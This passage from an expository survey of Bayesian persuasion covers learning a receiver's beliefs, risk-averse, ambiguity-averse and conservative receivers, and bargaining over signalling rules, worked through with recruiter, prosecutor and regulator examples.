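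*Learning to Design Information* (Li and Lin, 2025) uses this kind of search to learn what a receiver believes before he hears anything. It shows that a rule designed for almost the right belief can do arbitrarily badly, so the margin is essential. The main difficulty is that the receiver may cheat. A manager who expects many more posts could refuse a good lottery now to get better ones later. The sender therefore waits a fixed number of rounds before using each response. If the receiver cares less about the distant future than about today, cheating is worthwhile only when he would lose almost nothing by it, and then it distorts her estimate only slightly. Over T rounds, her total loss compared with a sender who knew his belief grows no faster than the square of log T.

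Learning is slower if each receiver also has private information, as with the platform whose customers read a review site. Vurankaya and Topcu make the platform's message gradually more encouraging. The share of customers who buy jumps whenever one more kind of review stops deterring them, and the size of the jump shows how common that review is. Their method needs few customers for each quantity it estimates, but the time needed to compute the final rule grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

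### Receivers who dislike risk in other ways

If someone does not maximise expected value, the points on a segment do not show what a lottery is worth to them. Suppose the manager values a gamble at its average ρ minus 0.2 times its standard deviation. The coin toss between 6 and 12 has a standard deviation of 3, so it is worth 8.4 to him, less than the 9 on the straight line between the two candidates.

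Whether this hurts the recruiter depends on his alternative. The other files on his desk are even riskier and worth only about 7.9 to him, so he now strictly prefers her recommendation. She can raise α to about 0.57 and get 9.14. But if an agency offers him someone worth exactly 9 for certain, she has to lower α to about 0.40 and gets 8.8. A ninth candidate worth 9 to him and 8.9 to her would then be better for her than the lottery, although the convex hull scan discards that candidate.

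*Persuading Risk-Conscious Agents* (Anunrojwong, Iyer and Lingenbrink, 2022) gives a method for any receiver whose value for an option depends continuously on his beliefs, even if that value is not the probability-weighted average of its values in each state. Bare recommendations may not be enough for such a receiver, such as the manager who would hire a known engineer or a known salesman but not someone equally likely to be either. The paper's example has four equally likely states, numbered 0 to 3, and the receiver acts only if he is at least two-thirds sure of state 0, of state 1 or of state 2. The sender names the state if it is 0, 1 or 2, and names one of those three at random if it is 3. Each message leaves the receiver 75 percent sure of the state she named, so he always acts. With only two messages, she can get him to act at most 3/8 of the time.

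Their construction replaces the hull of value pairs with one hull of beliefs for each option.

1. For each option, find all the beliefs at which the receiver would choose it.
2. Take the convex hull of each of these sets.
3. Choose how often he takes each option, and an average belief for it inside its hull, so that the averages combine to the prior. Among these choices, take the one that is best for the sender.
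4. Split each average into beliefs from the original set in step 1, and send a separate message for each.

For a receiver who maximises expected value, each set is already convex, so step 2 changes nothing and one message per option is enough. In the example, the beliefs that lead to action form three separate regions. The prior lies outside these regions but inside their convex hull, and step 4 recovers the three messages. The problem in step 3 is a convex programme, which software can usually solve efficiently. If there are only two options and the receiver's value function is convex, the problem becomes a linear programme, and the sender needs only messages that reveal the state or leave two states possible.

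Some people are ambiguity-averse, meaning they avoid gambles whose odds they don't know even when they accept gambles with known odds. *Persuasion with Ambiguous Communication* (Cheng, Klibanoff and colleagues, 2024) shows that a sender can exploit this by leaving it unclear which of two signalling rules she is using.

In their example, a regulator tests banks that are equally likely to be healthy or weak, and an investor chooses between two useful investments and a speculative one that pays only if the banks are weak. The regulator's best ordinary rule is equivalent to being fully honest three times in four and silent otherwise, which gives her 1.25. As long as the investor follows the recommendations, honesty gives both of them 1.5 and silence gives both 0.5. She would like to be honest more often, but a recommendation of the cautious investment would then make him so sure that the banks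 are weak that he would speculate. If he doesn't know the odds of honesty and silence and is ambiguity-averse, he acts as though silence, the worse rule, were more likely than it is. If he is averse enough, she can be honest, say, 85 percent of the time and get 1.35.

This requires two rules that both people rank the same way. The recruiter's coin toss cannot be split into two such rules, because candidate 3 is better for her and candidate 5 is better for the manager. Cheng and colleagues also prove, in a model where the receiver plans ahead consistently, that ambiguity never helps a sender whose receiver has only two options. Beauchêne, Li and Li had earlier found larger gains from ambiguity, but their receiver may depart from his own plan once a message arrives.

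### Receivers who do not follow Bayes' rule

People often change their minds less than the evidence warrants. Azrieli and Das (2026), in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, describe a conservative receiver whose new belief is a weighted average of the old belief and the correct one. If the weight on the old belief is 0.2, the judge convicts only when the correct probability of guilt is at least 0.55, and the prosecutor's conviction rate falls from 60 to 54.5 percent. De Clippel and Zhang, whose model Azrieli and Das extend, showed that the concave closure still gives the sender's best payoff when she sends a single message. The sender plots her payoff against the correct belief, using what the biased receiver would do when the evidence supports that belief.

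The recruiter's coin toss still works if the manager is conservative, meaning he revises his beliefs only partway. He values all the files equally at first, so a partial revision ranks them in the same order as a full one. Conservatism matters once he has an outside option. If an agency offer is worth 13 to him, a recommendation must be worth at least 14, because he values one worth 14 at only 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 14 = 13. The recruiter then has to name candidate 7 every time and gets a payoff of 6 instead of 7.

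A sender can also gain by persuading a conservative receiver in stages. After the prosecutor's first test clears a defendant, the conservative judge still thinks guilt is 6 percent likely, whereas a Bayesian judge would be certain of innocence and no later evidence would change her mind. The prosecutor can then run a second test that flags about 4 percent of innocent people, and the conservative judge will convict those it flags. This raises his overall conviction rate to 56.4 percent, and all the extra people convicted are innocent. Azrieli and Das prove that, in problems like this one, persuading in stages helps the sender with any receiver who never rules a state out completely and eventually learns from repeated evidence, provided the errors in the receiver's beliefs are not all in the same direction.

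### What the receiver gets

Another objection applies even when every assumption holds. The advice leaves the manager no better off, while the recruiter gets 9 instead of 5.5. It is hard to see why the manager should accept such a rule, or why a firm that employs them both should want it.

One response is for the firm to tell the recruiter to maximise ξ + wρ, where w is the weight on the manager's interests. If w is below 1/3, the best rule is still the fair coin. Between 1/3 and 1, it is to always recommend candidate 5, which gives the manager 12 and lowers the recruiter's payoff by 1. Between 1 and 2, it is to recommend candidate 7, and above 2, candidate 8. The firm must choose w, because the two scales have no common unit and the model does not determine a fair value.

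The second reply is that the manager can bargain. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Information Bargaining* that the standard model gives the sender both better information and the power to make a take-it-or-leave-it offer of a signalling rule. The receiver can always reject the offer by ignoring her, which gives (9, 5.5), so that is the outcome if they disagree. He may refuse a rule he considers unfair even when following it would leave him no worse off.

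The second advantage matters a lot here. If the manager could propose, he would announce that he will follow only a rule that is worth 14.25 to him. The recruiter could meet this demand by mixing candidates 7 and 8, which gives her 5.5, no more than she would get from silence. Moving the right to propose from her to him therefore raises his value from 9 to 14.25 and lowers hers from 9 to 5.5, while her information stays the same.

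Nash's bargaining solution lies between these extremes. It picks the frontier point that maximises the product of the two people's gains over disagreement, (ρ − 9)(ξ − 5.5). That point is candidate 5, where the product is 3 × 2.5 = 7.5. Rescaling either person's values doesn't change this choice, so, unlike the weighted sum, it needs no common unit. It also needs no lottery, although the recruiter must still resist naming candidate 3.

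Lin and colleagues test their framework by asking two language models, GPT-o3 and DeepSeek-R1, to solve such games. The results are weak evidence about what human managers would accept. Experiments suggest that people may not bargain hard over information. Aristidou, Coricelli and Vostroknutov (2019), in *Incentives or Persuasion?*, compared principals who influenced agents with money and principals who used information. The agents were more demanding about money, and the principals did better with information.
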